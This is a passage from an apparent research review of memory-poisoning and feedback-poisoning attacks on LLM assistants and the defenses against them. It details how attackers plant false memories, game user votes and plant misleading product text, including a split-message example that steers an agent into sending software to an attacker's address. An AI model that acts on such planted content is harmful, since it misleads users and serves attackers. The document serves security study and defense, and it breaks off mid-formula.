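For each attack on the shopping agent, Dong and colleagues used 15 starting requests, shortened the note five times, and mixed the attacker's requests with 50 from honest users. The attacker made about 90 requests in total, far fewer than the 340,000 ratings in Lam and Riedl's largest attacks. Each row of the table shows averages over nine attacks.

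| Agent | What the attacker wanted | Records stored as intended | Later requests misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4 | A different product | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | A different product | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Hospital records, GPT-4 | Another patient's data | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Hospital records, GPT-4 | A different medication | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| General questions, GPT-4 | A wrong answer | 100% | 68.9% |
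| General questions, GPT-4o | A wrong answer | 100% | 68.9% |

Overall, 98.2% of the attempts to store a record succeeded, and the agents followed the false reasoning in 76.8% of later requests about the chosen product, patient or topic. Performance on other requests hardly fell, except for the general-question agent, where it dropped by 10 points. An operator who watched only overall performance could therefore miss most of these attacks, as with shilling.

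The tests favored the attacker because no honest user had asked about the product in question, which left the attacker's records as the only ones about it. Eve would be in the same position as someone using fake profiles to promote a film that nobody else has rated. If thousands of customers had already bought the rival's toothbrush through the agent, their records would compete with hers for the three places among the examples.

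Dong and colleagues varied the number of honest requests from 25 to 100, though these were still about other things. The attack on the GPT-4o shopping agent kept working about 98% of the time, but the success rate for patient data fell from 69% to 31%. Dong and colleagues suggest that requests for patient data are short and look alike whichever patient they concern, so the software more often retrieved honest records instead of the attacker's. Honest data seems to help only when it is similar enough to the victim's request to be retrieved as an example.

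Wang, Chen and Yang (2026), in *MemPoison*, also object that attacks like MINJA assume memory software stores interactions directly, when much of it selects and rewrites what it keeps. The tests by Zang and colleagues in the previous section partly support this objection, since MINJA succeeded in 48% of cases when memory software processed the text first. Wang and colleagues then designed an attack to survive the rewriting, and it succeeded in up to 95% of cases. It attaches the false content to a made-up word that resembles a name, because language models tend to copy names unchanged when they summarize. A real brand name would presumably be copied unchanged too.

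### Which assistants share a memory?

Personal assistants generally keep each account's memory separate. When Anthropic merged the memories of Claude's chat and its office-work tool Cowork in August 2026, each user's memory stayed separate from other users', according to Hyrax's *Claude Unified Memory Changes What Your Agents Actually Know*. Dong and colleagues cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example of shared memory, but that setting appears to pool people's chats by letting OpenAI train on them, not by storing them in a shared memory.

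Shared memory is more common at work, where colleagues want an assistant to know what the team has decided. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Tag, which employees use together in the messaging program Slack. Fortune (2026) reported that everyone in a company can work with the same Claude "identity" and hand half-finished tasks to one another. Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works* explains where the memories go:

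| Where people talk to Claude | Where it saves notes | Who can get answers based on them |
|---|---|---|
| Public channel | A store for the whole Slack workspace | People in any channel |
| Private channel | That channel's own store | People in that channel |
| Direct message | Separate notes for that conversation | People in that conversation |

*SMSR* (2026), a study of memory defenses, points out that when users share a memory store, one user's interactions can affect every later user. In Claude Tag, a note from a public channel can reach people who have never opened that channel, including members of private channels, which also read the shared store. Suppose an employee with a stake in a printing firm tells Claude in one channel that the company has chosen that firm. Claude could then repeat the claim when someone in another department asks where to order brochures.

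Anthropic says that anyone in a channel can save, read and correct the channel's memory. Colleagues can therefore remove a false note, but an attacker could also remove a true one, such as a note that the printing firm had missed its deadlines.

Claude Tag is still a harder target than a public recommender. Eve can't open 100 accounts in someone else's company, so she would need an accomplice on the staff, a stolen account, or a document that Claude reads there. Everyone in the channel could also see her requests. Claude Tag saves selected notes instead of a full transcript, so it might not keep the records that MINJA depends on. The MINJA tests came before Claude Tag and don't show how well it would resist the attack.

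Wang and colleagues see similar designs emerging in medicine, where products such as Nuance's DAX Copilot summarize visits into records that several clinicians later read. A false entry in such a record would mislead those clinicians, but only about one patient.

Users' separate memories can still mix if the software searches all of them together. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Mudgal and colleagues in which such a search returned one user's entries to another. Dividing the store by user, searching only the user's own entries, or checking who owns each result could prevent this. The experiment concerned privacy, but a false preference could reach another user in the same way.

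### Votes that train everyone's model

An assistant can keep each user's memories separate and still learn from its users collectively. Many assistants have buttons for rating an answer, and a company can use those ratings to train the next version of the model. The model writes the answers, but users can largely determine what it writes through their prompts, so this is less safe than it looks.

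*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed how one user's votes on a model's responses could change its answers to other users. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and give a true statement for one result and a false one for the other. In one test, the false statement described an imaginary African animal called a wag. The attacker upvotes the false statement when it appears and downvotes the true one. Training on these votes then makes the model more likely to give the false answer, even to people who never mention a coin.

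The coin matters because training teaches little if the outcome was already certain. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the model gives the false one with probability $p$. The attacker can vote for it only when it appears, and each such vote has less effect the more likely the answer already was. In a simple model of training, the average effect per prompt is proportional to

$$p(1-p)$$

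If the model gives the false answer with probability $p$, then $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p=0.5$, where it equals 0.25. If the model gave the false answer only once in 100 tries, $p(1-p)$ would be about 0.01, so the attacker would need roughly 25 times as many prompts as at $p=0.5$.

Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on these votes mixed with ordinary feedback. They then asked it either to choose between a true and a false statement or to answer freely. The table shows results for the main training method.

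| False content | Attacker's examples | Ordinary examples | Chose the false option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imaginary animal) | 0 | – | 5% |
| Imaginary animal | 200 | 1,800 | 65% |
| None (financial news) | 0 | – | 34% |
| Fake financial news | 200 | 1,800 | 81% |
| Fake financial news | 100 | 10,000 | 73% |
| Insecure program code | 200 | 1,800 | 53% |

The fifth row is the most worrying for an operator, because the attacker supplied only about 1% of the examples. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of false examples matters more than their share. They attribute this to the false examples all pushing the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback on other subjects does little to counteract them. Lam and Riedl's fake users had a similar advantage with films that few real people had rated.

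The effect was much weaker when the model answered freely. With up to 2,000 false examples in a set of 5,000, it went back to its original answers about the imaginary animal and the financial news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 false examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception, because with only 200 false examples, 60% of the model's programs left out a check that protects a connection from eavesdroppers.

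Hillel and colleagues suspect that it is easier to make a model favor something it has already learned than to teach it a new fact. They didn't test product recommendations, but if they are right, a well-known brand would be easier to promote than Eve's new book. The model has already learned that the brand is one reasonable choice among several, so the votes would only have to make it the usual one.

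A second training method, DPO, produced much smaller effects of 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for free answers. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable, though the difference seems too large for that. They also note that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't examine, and their models were far smaller than the ones behind popular assistants. The experiment shows that some users' votes can change the assistant other users get, but it is weak evidence of how many votes an attacker would need against a commercial assistant.

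### What a rare reaction is worth

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on users' reactions to its Meta AI assistant. Users can hold a finger on an answer and give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of the assistant's messages received one. Meta used these reactions to train a separate reward model, which estimates how likely an answer is to get a heart. Meta then trained the assistant to give answers that scored well on this estimate as well as on helpfulness and safety.

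A test on live users compared three versions of the assistant, with at least a million prompts for each. The version trained with the strongest emphasis on hearts received 28% more of them than the version trained without them. At a starting rate of 0.1%, that is about three more hearts per 10,000 messages, but the training made the answers more cheerful for everyone who used that version. Too much emphasis on hearts could also lead to repeated closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

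When users react to few messages, each false reaction helps an attacker more. Suppose a service sends a billion messages and users put a heart on a million of them. Eve gets the assistant to recommend her book 1,000 times and adds a heart each time. She then accounts for one in a million messages but about one in a thousand hearts.

Han and colleagues gave hearts even more weight by making loved answers 10% of their million training examples, so that the reward model would have enough of them to learn from. If they drew those 100,000 loved answers at random from the service in this example, about 100 would be Eve's, compared with only about one if they drew a million messages at random.

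Hillel and colleagues' strongest result also used 100 false examples, but among 10,000 others instead of a million. We don't know whether 100 would still be enough. Meta's procedure also differs in ways that probably make Eve's task harder. Her hearts train the reward model, which may learn only that people like enthusiastic recommendations. Even if it learned to favor her book, the assistant would have to mention the book during its own training before the reward model could reinforce such mentions. Attacks that target a common type of answer therefore seem more likely to succeed than attacks that promote one obscure product.

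On the other hand, Han and colleagues found that heart reactions clustered in a few kinds of conversation, including recommendations. They also did little to filter the reactions. Lightly filtering out those that rewarded unsafe answers made only a marginal difference, so they kept such examples and relied on the safety score to counteract them. A safety score designed to penalize harmful answers probably wouldn't penalize a recommendation for an ordinary novel.

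### Borrowing from people with similar tastes

Some researchers have added collaborative filtering to assistants. If an assistant knows little about a person, it can look at what similar people wrote. *Retrieval Augmented Generation with Collaborative Filtering for Personalized Text Generation* (Shi, Zang and Zheng, 2025) describes one version, called CFRAG.

CFRAG first turns each user's history of documents, such as reviews or articles, into a list of numbers. Nobody has labeled which users are alike, so CFRAG makes two altered copies of each person's history, for example by leaving out some documents or changing their order. It learns to give copies of the same history similar numbers and different people's histories different numbers. It can then find the few users whose numbers are closest to Alice's.

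Next, it searches the histories of this small group, which includes Alice, for documents that suit her request. It scores each document like this:

$$\text{score}=(1-\alpha)\,s(\text{request},\text{document})+\alpha\,s(\text{Alice},\text{document})$$

Here $s$ measures similarity and $\alpha$ sets how much Alice's general tastes count. A second model reranks the candidates, and the top five go into the language model's context with the request.

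Other people's documents improved the results. With the Llama 3 model, CFRAG chose the right tag for a film 53.4% of the time, compared with 49.4% when it searched only the user's own history. When it predicted the star rating of a product review from its text, its average error was 0.28 stars with similar users' documents and 0.34 without them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoPersona* that two people can be alike in one respect and different in another. Their system divides each person's tastes and habits into a few aspects, such as preferred genres and how critical their reviews are. A language model summarizes each aspect and rates how much evidence there is for it. The system then links each user to up to five others for each aspect, so it can use one person's taste in genres and another person's tone to personalize for the same user.

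It uses these links in two ways. It puts the neighbors' summaries into the language model's context, sometimes with short quotations from their reviews. It also combines the neighbors' numbers with Alice's own, giving the neighbors more weight when there is less evidence about her. Leaving out the processing that follows, the combination is

$$h=\gamma\,e_{\text{Alice}}+(1-\gamma)\,\bar e_{\text{neighbors}}$$

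where $e_{\text{Alice}}$ describes Alice, $\bar e_{\text{neighbors}}$ is the neighbors' average, and $\gamma$ rises with the evidence about her. When CoPersona wrote book reviews in the style of particular people, they overlapped more with the real reviews than those of earlier methods.

### How a fake neighbor could get in

Eve could use a text version of a segment attack against either system. She would open an account, write reviews that sound like a typical fantasy reader's, and include one that praises her own book. To influence Alice's assistant, the account has to be among Alice's nearest neighbors, the praise has to match Alice's request well enough to be included in the language model's context, and the model has to act on it.

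The small number of neighbors would help Eve. Lam and Riedl's recommender averaged 20 people's ratings, while CFRAG and CoPersona use only a handful of users. It would also help her that a copied review, unlike a rating, isn't averaged with anything.

People with short histories would be the most exposed in CoPersona. Suppose two of Alice's five neighbors are fake. The fakes contribute 32% of the combined numbers if there is little evidence about her taste in genres and $\gamma$ is 0.2, but 4% if there is plenty and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The problem would also affect people who aren't new, since Zhang and colleagues found that 97% of the people in their book data lacked strong evidence for at least one aspect.

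CoPersona can also multiply each neighbor's similarity to Alice by a weight that favors neighbors whose tastes are well documented. Suppose the weight is 1 for strong evidence and 0.7 for moderate evidence. A real reader with a similarity of 0.90 and moderate evidence would score 0.63, while a fake one with a similarity of 0.80 and strong evidence would score 0.80. Eve can write reviews that make her account's tastes as clear as she likes, but real people rarely write reviews for that purpose. She wouldn't need to write many, since the system summarized at most six reviews per person in the tests.

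Other features would make Eve's attack harder. In CFRAG, her documents would have to compete with Alice's own for the same five places. In CoPersona, a summary of Eve's account might mention a love of fantasy but leave out the book. Eve also can't see most people's conversations with an assistant, so they would be harder to imitate than public film ratings.

Nobody appears to have published a test of such an attack. The experiments on CFRAG and CoPersona measured how well the systems served honest users. The closest evidence comes from recommenders, where the segment attack worked with little knowledge of individual users. This suggests that developers should test for such attacks before releasing such a system to the public.

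### Text that every assistant reads

A seller can also reach many users without posing as one of them, because assistants and recommenders read the descriptions sellers write. In *Get the Agents Drunk*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied recommenders in which each item has its own language-model agent with a memory. The memory normally changes as users interact with the item, so a misleading description might lose influence over time. Their attack, DrunkAgent, rewrites one item's description to make the item more attractive and to keep its agent's memory from updating properly.

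The attacker needs no fake accounts and knows only public information. A program tests descriptions of the item on a substitute recommender, where the item competes with popular ones for a generic imaginary customer who enjoys listening to CDs. The idea is that a description that beats popular items for a typical customer should work for many real ones. Yang and colleagues report that DrunkAgent promoted items better than earlier attacks on several such recommenders and that existing defenses didn't stop it. They also consider editing a description cheaper than hiring people to write fake reviews.

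Plain advertising claims can work too. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose the product that best fit a shopper's request. One product met every requirement, and the others each missed one. They then added a claim to one of the worse products, such as that it had sold more than 10,000 units in the past month.

Four large models chose the right product 84% to 90% of the time without the sales claim, but only 56% to 71% with it. A single sentence was enough to lower their accuracy because they had no sales data to check it against.

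Resisting commands didn't protect a model from the sales claim. When a product's text told the model to ignore the other options, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 40.5%, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose slightly. Yet Gemini 3 Pro did worst of the models when the text contained the sales claim. A defense that looks only for instructions would miss that claim, which an honest seller might also write.

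The effect depended on how close the options were. In a similar test about hiring, GPT-4o was easily swayed when the best candidate met one more requirement than the others, but hardly at all when the difference was two. Products in a real shop are often about equally suitable, so a seller may need only a small advantage for many assistants to recommend its product. Telling GPT-4o to beware of such claims reduced the damage done by the sales claim from 19.5 points to 8.5. Each choice was among only about five options, and newer models may do better.

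## Do the detection methods carry over to an assistant's memory?

Most methods for finding fake profiles compare each account with many others. But if an assistant keeps a separate memory for each user, a detector can examine only that user's entries, nearly all of which are genuine. It has to find one false entry in a real person's record instead of a fake account.

### One person's memory has no crowd

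RDMA, DegSim and PCA all need other users' data, so none of them works on a single user's memory. A detector could instead compare Alice's entries with each other, but she probably has too few, on too many different subjects. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT data donated by 80 people and found 2,050 memory entries belonging to 65 of them, or about 32 each. One entry might give the user's name and another describe a fear of failure. Entries this varied don't form a pattern, so a false entry about taste in books wouldn't stand out.

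Recommender detectors also treat unusual data as suspicious. In an assistant's memory, an unusual entry, such as a new allergy, may be the one most worth keeping. If Eve plants an interest in fantasy novels, the entry looks just like a real new hobby.

An entry that contradicts an older one may still be true, because people change. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) gives the example of a user who has always wanted detailed technical explanations. In the sixth week, a sentence appears saying that the user now wants short summaries without code. The user may have become a manager, may want brevity only in certain meetings, or may have been sarcastic after a long answer. The sentence could also come from an attacker's document. All four can look the same to the assistant at that moment.

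### Could a provider compare memories across users?

A provider that stores many users' assistant memories could search them for repeated sentences. This might work well against the promotional buttons that Microsoft found, since everyone who clicks a given button sends the same prompt. If a recommendation for the same invoicing company suddenly appeared in thousands of memories, the provider would have good reason to investigate.

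Memory software doesn't always keep the attacker's wording, however. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues had to track exact, reworded and partial copies of their attack text, and a search for identical sentences would find only the exact copies. A search by meaning would find more copies, but it would also match more genuine preferences that many people share. And if an agent keeps its memory on the user's computer, the provider may have no memories to compare.

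Such a search would also involve very private data. Dash, Wu and colleagues found that 28% of the entries contained personal data as defined by European law, and 52% contained psychological information. ChatGPT had saved health information about 35% of the participants.

Differential privacy can limit what the results reveal. It adds random noise so that the results would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. Holland (2025), in *An Iconic Heavy Hitter Algorithm Made Private*, shows that a program can find frequent items efficiently under this kind of protection. But it has to ignore rare items, since reporting a sentence that only one person's memory contains would expose that person. In a simple version, the program reports a sentence only if its noisy count exceeds

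$$1+\frac{k}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{k}{2\delta}$$

Here $k$ is the largest number of entries per person, $\epsilon$ limits one person's influence on the results, and $\delta$ is a small allowed chance that this protection fails. With 32 entries per person, $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-9}$, the threshold is about 750 people. The provider would notice a mass campaign but probably miss one that reached 200 well-chosen customers. *Scalable Differentially Private Sketches under Continual Observation* (2025) also warns that too high a threshold excludes truly frequent items. Differential privacy protects only the results, so the provider's software would still have to read everyone's memories, for a purpose users may not expect.

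### Attacks without a command

Another option is to judge each entry by its wording. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection filters on MPBench. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large language model. It caught 84% of attacks with recognizable signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 43% of attacks without them. An attack without such signs might state that re-entering a password on a certain website is standard procedure.

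Adapting the filters to memory poisoning didn't solve the problem. PromptArmor's overall detection rate fell from 68% to 62%. Another filter, PIGuard, got better at catching subtle attacks but slightly worse at catching obvious ones. It ended up detecting both kinds at nearly the same rate, but caught fewer than half of each.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, used even plainer attacks. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, and the planted memory was an ordinary exchange in which the assistant said the user had 15. Karunanidhi's filter had caught 83% of prompt injections hidden in outside content, but it let through all 360 of these false memories. They made up only 1.2% of the stored memories but reduced the share of questions answered correctly from 85% to 30%.

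The attacker knew which questions to expect and wrote three false memories for each, so a less informed attacker would probably do less damage. But the filter's failure isn't surprising, because nothing in the sentence about playlists shows that the number is wrong, and a filter that already had the right number would have little need for the memory.

### Harm split across several entries

An attacker can also divide a false message into parts that each look harmless. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this with a benchmark called *MemPoison*, which is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' attack of the same name. In one example, the attacker mentions that a company has two systems for releasing software, then says that the new one is faster, and finally gives an address for it that belongs to the attacker. An assistant that retrieves all three statements may send the company's software to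 that address.

The benchmark has 1,227 cases, of which 661 target preferences. Besides split messages, it includes single harmful entries and entries that take effect only in certain situations, such as when the user prepares a monthly report. Gao and colleagues ran the cases on ten language models with three types of memory. The table shows how often the assistant did what the attacker wanted.

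| Defense | Single entry | Split across entries | Waits for a situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Consistency check before saving | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Language model judges entries before saving | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Filter for unusually novel entries | 41% | 20% | 54% |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Consistency, novelty and source combined | 4% | 12% | 14% |

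Checking entries for consistency before saving them prevented about nine-tenths of the successful single-entry attacks but only slightly more than half of those split across several entries. Gao and colleagues call this a structural blind spot, which is fair because the check considers one entry at a time, though it still helped considerably.

Split attacks resemble group shilling, in which several fake users work together. Chen and colleagues (2005) found such groups by looking for the target their members share. *Towards a Tricksy Group Shilling Attack Model against Recommender Systems* (2012) later presented carefully designed groups that are hard for traditional detectors to find.

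A shared target is less useful for finding split memories. Every fake profile in a push attack has to rate the promoted item, but only one of the three statements in the example contains the attacker's address. All three are about releasing software, but so are many genuine memories of a user who does that for a living.

A split attack is easier to break than a group of fake profiles. If a detector removes 30% of a group of 50 fake profiles, the remaining 35 can still push the item. If it has a 30% chance of catching each part of a three-part message, and the attack needs all three, it has a 66% chance of stopping the attack. The parts also have to be retrieved together. When Gao and colleagues tested split attacks against defenses that act before saving, 39% of the attacks got into memory but were never fully retrieved. This may explain why a preference for reliable sources worked better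 on split messages than on single entries, since moving one part down the ranking can be enough to stop the attack.

A defender can also check retrieved memory entries together before the assistant uses them. A store of 1,000 entries has over 166 million possible groups of three, but the software in these tests retrieved only three entries at a time, so a defender would have only one such group to check per retrieval. Lin and colleagues warn that slightly biased memories can together change an assistant's behavior long before any single entry triggers a filter. Checking retrieved entries together might catch some of these cases, though it would add work to every request.

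### What a 5.6% error rate would do to a memory

Seo, Choi and colleagues showed in *MEMORY Wins All* (2027) that ordinary-looking opinions in social-media comments could enter a personal agent's memory and change its later answers. As a defense, they had a language model check each new or changed entry for one-sided content that might influence the user's decisions. The model caught 5,748 of 7,000 planted entries (82.1%) and wrongly flagged 56 of 1,000 neutral comments (5.6%).

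At that rate, the filter would wrongly flag 56 entries in a store of 1,000 genuine memories. If the store also contained ten planted entries, the filter would catch about eight, so only one in eight flagged entries would be planted. Deleting all the flagged entries could remove something important, such as a note about an allergy. Asking the user about all 64 would be tedious. For someone with 32 memories, the filter would wrongly flag about two.

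The real error rate could be much higher, because Seo and colleagues measured it on neutral public comments instead of the memories an assistant saves about its users. Genuine preferences are one-sided, and an assistant saves "The user prefers trains to planes" because it could influence a decision. The filter was also weaker against the content most likely to attract paid manipulation, catching 69% of the advertising entries and 63% of the political ones.

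### Can a content filter ever come with a guarantee?

In *SMSR*, Tarun Sharma presents a theorem that no fixed filter based only on content can guarantee protection against an attacker who adapts to it. The filter is a function $f(m,q)$ that returns 1 to use a memory $m$ for a request $q$, or 0 to leave it out. "Fixed" means that it always makes the same decision about the same memory and request.

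The proof assumes that for any request, an attacker can write fluent text that the software will score as close to the request in meaning as the attacker wants. The attacker writes a long passage of this kind and adds a false claim, short enough that it hardly changes the score. Sharma concludes that the passage gets through the filter, so the filter can't guarantee any limit on the attacker's success.

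As stated, the theorem can't hold for every filter. A filter that always returns 0 is fixed and judges only content, but no attack can get through it. An attacker also can't get past a filter that admits only statements from an approved list, unless the list contains something harmful. The theorem therefore must also assume that the filter keeps admitting fluent text relevant to the request. Even then, the proof shows only that a false claim needn't affect a test of relevance. A filter might still reject the passage for another reason, for example because it names a product.

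A filter that sees only a stored sentence and the user's request can't tell a true memory from a false one when the wording and the request are the same. Suppose "The user prefers Eve's novels" is true of Bob but false of Alice, and Eve has planted it in the memory of Alice's assistant. Bob and Alice both ask for something to read. If the filter admits the sentence for Bob, it also admits it for Alice, and if it blocks the sentence to protect Alice, Bob loses a real preference. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the chance of admission is the same for both.

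So a better language model can't solve the problem by reading the sentence more carefully. A filter can still help without a guarantee, as the consistency check in *MemPoison* did. Sharma's experiment tested three simple filters, including a list of forbidden words, and text written to evade them succeeded in all 15 scenarios. This result is consistent with the theorem, but it is weak evidence of how often better filters would fail.

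### Source, timing, repetition and conflict

The argument about Alice and Bob no longer applies if the detector can use more than the sentence itself. For example, a record of each entry's source could show that Bob typed his preference himself, while Alice's came from Eve's website. The source is useful evidence of whether an entry is true, but not proof.

Karunanidhi tested a system that ranks memories by how closely they match the request and how trusted their source is. At the original setting, the preference for trusted sources was too weak to have a measurable effect. The false memories repeated the wording of the expected questions, which raised their ranking more than their source lowered it. Strengthening this preference raised accuracy from 32% to 70% when most outside content was harmless. But when the correct answers came from outside sources, accuracy fell to 4% because the system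 never retrieved them. An assistant set up this way might fail to retrieve a flight time from an airline's email.

The record of a text's source can also be misleading. Alice may paste part of Eve's page into a chat, and the text then appears to come from Alice. Lin and colleagues note that a summary can also hide an untrusted origin. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes an attack in which the source is openly labeled but the assistant still attributes someone else's preference to its user. A useful record therefore has to state both who supplied the text and whose preference it describes.

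Timing helps detect fake profiles in recommender systems because they often arrive together. The algorithm in *A Novel Kalman Filter Based Shilling Attack Detection Algorithm* (2019) first searches for a suspicious period and then for the fake profiles within it. An attack on an assistant's memory may need only one false entry, so there may be no burst to find. But a preference is still suspicious if it appears just after the assistant has read a web page, in a session where the user never mentioned the subject.

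The same odd sentence appearing in the memories of unrelated people is evidence of an attack. Repetition within one person's memory shouldn't count as confirmation that the sentence is true, since all the copies may come from one document.

In *MemPoison*, the best single signal of a one-entry attack was a conflict between the entry and what the user had said. This signal can't reveal a false preference about a subject the user has never discussed. It may also fail to prevent omissions like those in *Remembered as Brief*, because a planted preference for short answers may not contradict anything in the memory.

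Hossain and colleagues prove a limit for rules that use only the source and the time since the user last confirmed the old preference:

$$A+R\ge 1-D$$

$A$ is the share of planted changes the rule accepts, and $R$ is the share of genuine changes it rejects. $D$ measures how different the two kinds of change look on these signals when the attacker imitates genuine changes as closely as possible. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they never overlap. If $D$ is 0.6, a rule that accepts only 10% of planted changes must reject at least 30% of genuine ones.

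The paper's own system, CAPTURE, also uses the history of the user's preferences. It can save a new preference, limit it to one situation, or hold it back for about two weeks while waiting for confirmation. The table shows how often the assistant's answers in simulated conversations followed genuine and planted changes in preference. The adaptive attacker rephrased each attack to get past the defense.

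| Rule | Genuine changes followed | Planted changes followed | Planted changes followed, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favor recent memories | 86% | 52% | – |
| Accept only what arrives from the user | 74% | 20% | 22% |
| CAPTURE | 84% | 12% | 25% |

Once the attacker adapted, CAPTURE was no longer more secure than the simple source rule, but it still followed more of the genuine changes. Against the source rule, only 5% of attacks succeeded when they came directly from a document, but 44% succeeded when the user had pasted in the attacker's text.

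CAPTURE can also ask the user when it is unsure, at most once in 12 interactions on average. The limit above doesn't apply to asking, because the answer provides new information. Another test used the histories of 40 real people, but it supplied their stored answers and treated them as always correct. Real users may approve a false preference without reading it closely.

Users could also check their assistant's memory, but they may not see everything in it. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested commercial assistants by giving them personal details. ChatGPT's memory page listed about 40% of these details and Claude's listed about 25%, while Gemini and Copilot listed none. Asking about a specific detail revealed more than the memory pages did, so Alice might learn more by asking her assistant what it knows about her taste in books.

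## Do the robust methods carry over to an assistant's memory?

The protection Yan and Van Roy proved for people with long rating histories holds only if those histories are honest. In an assistant, the attacker writes to the owner's history, so relying on that history can help the attacker.

In the earlier example of a linear recommender, 10% of the profiles were fake, and ten genuine ratings from Alice gave the honest profiles about 260 times as much weight as the fake ones. Suppose Eve can plant ratings in Alice's history. She picks ratings that the fake profiles predict with a probability of 90% and the honest profiles with a probability of 30%. Each planted rating divides the honest profiles' advantage by three, so five reduce it from 260 to about 1, and a sixth would give the fake profiles most of the weight.

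If Alice's assistant keeps a private memory, Eve can plant false memories in it without creating any fake profiles. The bound on distortion counts only fake profiles, so it is zero however many false memories she plants. A useful guarantee for a private memory has to limit the effect of a false entry.

### Signing entries and taking a vote

PORE limited the effect of fake users by letting recommenders trained on random groups of people vote. *SMSR* takes a similar vote over random samples of memories and also signs each entry. It works like this:

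1. When the assistant saves an entry, the server adds a signature, which is a code calculated from the entry's text, session and time with a secret key.
2. When a user asks a question, the software ignores entries without a valid signature and retrieves the $m$ most relevant of the rest.
3. The model answers the question $R$ times, each time with a new random sample of $k$ of these entries.
4. A second model judges each answer to be correct, malicious or neither. The user gets an answer with the most common verdict.

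The signature stops someone who breaks into the database and adds entries directly. It reduced the success rate of such attacks from 93–100% to zero. But an entry that the assistant saves through its normal software gets a valid signature even if the content came from Eve, so the vote has to deal with those.

If $t$ of the $m$ candidates are false, the probability that a sample contains none of them is

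$$p=\binom{m-t}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

Tarun Sharma, who designed SMSR, assumes the worst, which is that the model gives the attacker's answer whenever its sample contains a false entry. The attack then succeeds if more than half of the samples contain one. The probability of this is

$$\delta=\sum_{i=\lceil R/2\rceil}^{R}\binom{R}{i}(1-p)^i\,p^{R-i}$$

Suppose the software retrieves 20 candidates, one of them false, and takes five samples of five. Each sample has a 25% chance of including the false entry. The chance that exactly three samples include it is $10\times0.25^3\times0.75^2$, or 8.8%. Four samples add 1.5% and five add 0.1%, so the attack succeeds at most 10.4% of the time. The limit rises quickly with more false entries:

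| False entries among 20 | Samples with at least one | Limit on attack success | Candidates needed for a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10.4% | 21 |
| 2 | 45% | 40.2% | 39 |
| 3 | 60% | 68.4% | 57 |

Sharma tested the method on an invented company's assistant, which answered questions about policies such as expense limits. With 20 genuine memories and one signed false memory, the attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials. In a more realistic test, where the attacker only sent ordinary requests and the assistant itself saved the false memory, the method reduced the success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. With only ten genuine memories, one false memory succeeded in 38% to 43% of trials, depending on its wording.

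This protection lowered the share of ordinary questions the assistant answered correctly from 90% to 85%, because a random sample can leave out the entry that contains the answer. It also takes ten model calls instead of one, five for the answers and five for the verdicts.

The proof doesn't cover ties. With three possible verdicts, two malicious answers can tie with two correct ones if the judge rates the fifth as neither. If the software settled such ties in the attacker's favor, the limit for one false entry among 20 would be 36.7% instead of 10.4%. An operator can avoid this by never choosing the malicious verdict in a tie.

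### When a preference rests on one memory

The judge is a serious obstacle to using this method for preferences, because it needs a correct answer to compare against before it can call another answer malicious. A company can look up its own expense limit, though a judge given the limit could reject the false answer without a vote. If Alice asks for something to read, there is no official answer to look up, and Eve's novel may be a reasonable suggestion.

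Dropping the judge and recommending whichever book appears in the most answers could make the attack easier, because honest answers tend to vary while answers based on the same false entry agree. In one of Sharma's tests, the attack succeeded in 14 of 15 scenarios when the system counted identical answers, but in only two when the judge sorted the same answers by verdict. If each clean sample led to a different novel, Eve's would need only two of the five votes to win. With one false entry among 20 candidates, the chance of that is about 37%.

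The method also treats true entries the same way as false ones. Suppose Alice once told her assistant that she can't stand graphic violence. If this is one of 20 candidates, only a quarter of the samples will include it on average, and it will influence a majority of them 10.4% of the time. Alice could increase its influence by repeating it, but Eve could do the same with false entries.

An assistant may also store too few memories about each user for this kind of sampling. The people who donated their ChatGPT data had about 32 entries each, across all subjects. If Alice has three memories about reading, a sample of 20 would have to include 17 entries about other subjects, such as her job or her diet.

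SMSR's closest competitor in these tests, a consensus method based on A-MemGuard, answers once with the retrieved memories and once without, and uses the answer without memories if the two disagree. This cut attack success to 3.8%, compared with 8.0% for SMSR, but without a guarantee. But when the memories are preferences, the two answers ought to disagree, because the model has no information about Alice's tastes without her memories. The method would therefore remove much of the personalization along with the attack.

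A signature can't show whether a preference is really Alice's. *MutMem* (2026), which describes another system of signed memories, distinguishes an entry's authorization and integrity from its truth and notes that a false claim can have a valid signature. If the assistant mistakes an opinion on Eve's page for Alice's, the signature proves only that the assistant saved the entry and that nobody has altered it since.

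### Trust that a writer has to earn

Under the influence limiter, other users had to improve Alice's predictions before they could change them much. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, applies a related idea to a memory that several AI agents can write to. Each agent has a trust score, which in the tests was

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

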